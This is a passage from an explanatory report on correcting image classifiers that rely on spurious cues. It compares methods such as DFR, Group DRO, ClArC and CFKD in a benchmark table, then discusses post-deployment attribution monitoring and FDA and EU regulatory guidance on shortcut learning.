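- **DFR** (deep feature reweighting) retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of images from each combination of class and cue.
- **Group DRO**, the method from the Waterbirds comparison, here retrains the whole network.
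- **P-ClArC** finds a direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue, and removes that component from every image's features.
- **RR-ClArC** retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.

The table gives the average accuracy (%) over the four combinations of class and cue. A model that used only the cue would score 50%. "Both" means each class usually came with its own version of the cue, and "one" means only one class did.

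| Images and cue | Classes tied to cue | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares: background brightness | Both | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Squares: background brightness | One | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling: watermark boldness | Both | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Smiling: watermark boldness | One | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
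| Blond hair: gender | Both | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond hair: gender | One | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Lymph-node tissue: hospital | Both | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Lymph-node tissue: hospital | One | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Ovarian follicles: size | Both | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Average | | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 |

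CFKD did best in six of the nine cases and raised the average by about 19 points. It made no difference in the second tissue dataset, and the researchers couldn't tell why from its counterfactuals. DFR gained 10 points on the follicles, where it had 93 images for each combination of class and cue. With eight images per combination, its results ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 8. This supports collecting more counter-examples where possible.

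Some results were worse than the averages suggest. In three of the four artificially biased datasets with both classes tied to the cue, the CFKD model's accuracy on its worst combination of class and cue was only 46–52%. The performance of methods that need cue labels also depended on the quality of those labels. With labels from SpRAy, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicles was 68.8%, lower than with no correction.

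The two papers are not independent evidence for CFKD, because Delzer and Bender are authors of both and the five shared CFKD results are identical. Also, the teacher in these comparisons was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Few developers have such data, and those who do could deploy the teacher itself.

Bender and colleagues found that a human teacher improved the model, but tested this only on the squares. With a teacher that answered at random, the model did no better than guessing, so the improvement came from the teacher's judgements and not just from extra images. Accuracy also depended on the counterfactual method. With FastDiME in place of SCE, it still reached 88.1% on the squares but fell to 50.8% on the tissue images, below the uncorrected model's 55.3%.

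Starting from a large pretrained model doesn't remove the need for correction. For the same tissue images, the researchers trained classifiers on top of UNI, a model pretrained on tissue images. Accuracy was 70.6% when they left UNI unchanged and 67.9% when they adjusted it. CFKD raised these to 75.2% and 70.6%, gains of 4.6 and 2.7 points, compared with 23 points for a network trained from scratch.

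Whichever method the developer uses, the retrained model needs its own audit. Repeating the background swap on the same 400 pictures would show whether the flip rate had fallen, but if the developer trained on edited copies of those pictures, the auditor should also use new ones.

### When removing a cue costs accuracy

A successful correction can lower the held-out score, as it does when the small model switches from the background shortcut to the animal evidence. The switch improves accuracy at any site where the background agrees with the label less than 90% of the time, so a lower held-out score is not a good enough reason to reject a correction.

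Some methods lose more accuracy than necessary. On the squares, Delzer and Bender found that Group DRO got more of the counter-examples right but made new mistakes on images that followed the usual pattern. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC improved on the counter-examples without this loss. However, P-ClArC risks removing useful evidence, because it removes the cue for every class, even if the cue is valid for one of them.

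Removing a cue can also do lasting harm if the model was using it properly. The classifier that subtracts background brightness to correct for lighting would get worse everywhere if the developer hid the background. The auditor should therefore first check that changing the cue makes correct predictions wrong, not just that it changes the score.

### Monitoring attributions in use

After deployment, correct labels often arrive late or not at all, which makes accuracy hard to track. For tabular data, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, propose tracking attributions instead. They compute Shapley values for the validation data and for new data, then train a second classifier to tell the two sets of values apart. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference. A clearly higher AUC means the model is responding differently to the new data, and the second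 classifier's coefficients suggest which features are involved. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, recommends doing this before the predictions reach users.

Attributions can reveal changes that checks on single features miss. In one simulation, Mougan and colleagues introduced a correlation of 0.2 between two features without changing the distribution of either one. Separate tests on the two features missed the change, but tests on their Shapley values detected it easily. Attributions can also change while the distribution of predictions stays the same, for example when two features swap distributions in a model that adds them up.

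Yet this monitoring could miss the small model's main failure. At a site where the background is uninformative, each kind of scenery still appears in half the pictures, so the background's attribution is still +3 in half of them and −3 in the rest. Only the agreement between animal and background changes, falling from 86% to 50%. Mougan and colleagues compare the attributions with a linear classifier, whose AUC would stay at 0.5 even though the small model was now no better than guessing. A decision tree could use the disagreements between animal and background to reach an AUC of about 0.68.

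An alarm also doesn't mean accuracy has fallen, because the model may be handling the new data correctly. If the audit has identified a cue, a more direct check is to label a small sample of new inputs from time to time and see whether the cue still agrees with the label.

### What regulators ask for

In its draft guidance, the FDA warns that models can learn features specific to a scanner or clinical site, and gives the example of rulers in photographs of melanoma. It adds that spurious correlations are particularly hard to notice if the validation data contain the same ones. The agency therefore asks for information about how representative the datasets are and whether the test data are independent, for example because they come from completely different clinical sites. These recommendations concern the data and don't call for measuring how much the model relies on a cue. They are not binding,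 and *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described the document as a draft in May 2026.

Team-NB and IG-NB's questionnaire *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) comes closer to an explanation audit. It sets out what notified bodies, the organisations that certify medical devices for the EU market, regard as good practice. Its questions include whether the manufacturer has analysed how the type and location of data collection affect the data, and whether it has ruled out label leakage, where the input reveals the answer.

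Three further questions cover whether the manufacturer considers showing which features drove individual decisions, working out how features would have to change to produce a different prediction, and plotting how predictions depend on feature values. These questions correspond closely to the three families of explanation method and apply to "tabular data in particular", although many known shortcuts in medical AI involve images.

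Most questions in the document cite a regulation or standard, but these three do not. The questionnaire is not mandatory, and it leaves the specific requirements of the EU's AI Act to a later revision. A manufacturer could answer yes to all three questions without measuring a flip rate or deciding how much reliance on a spurious feature is acceptable.
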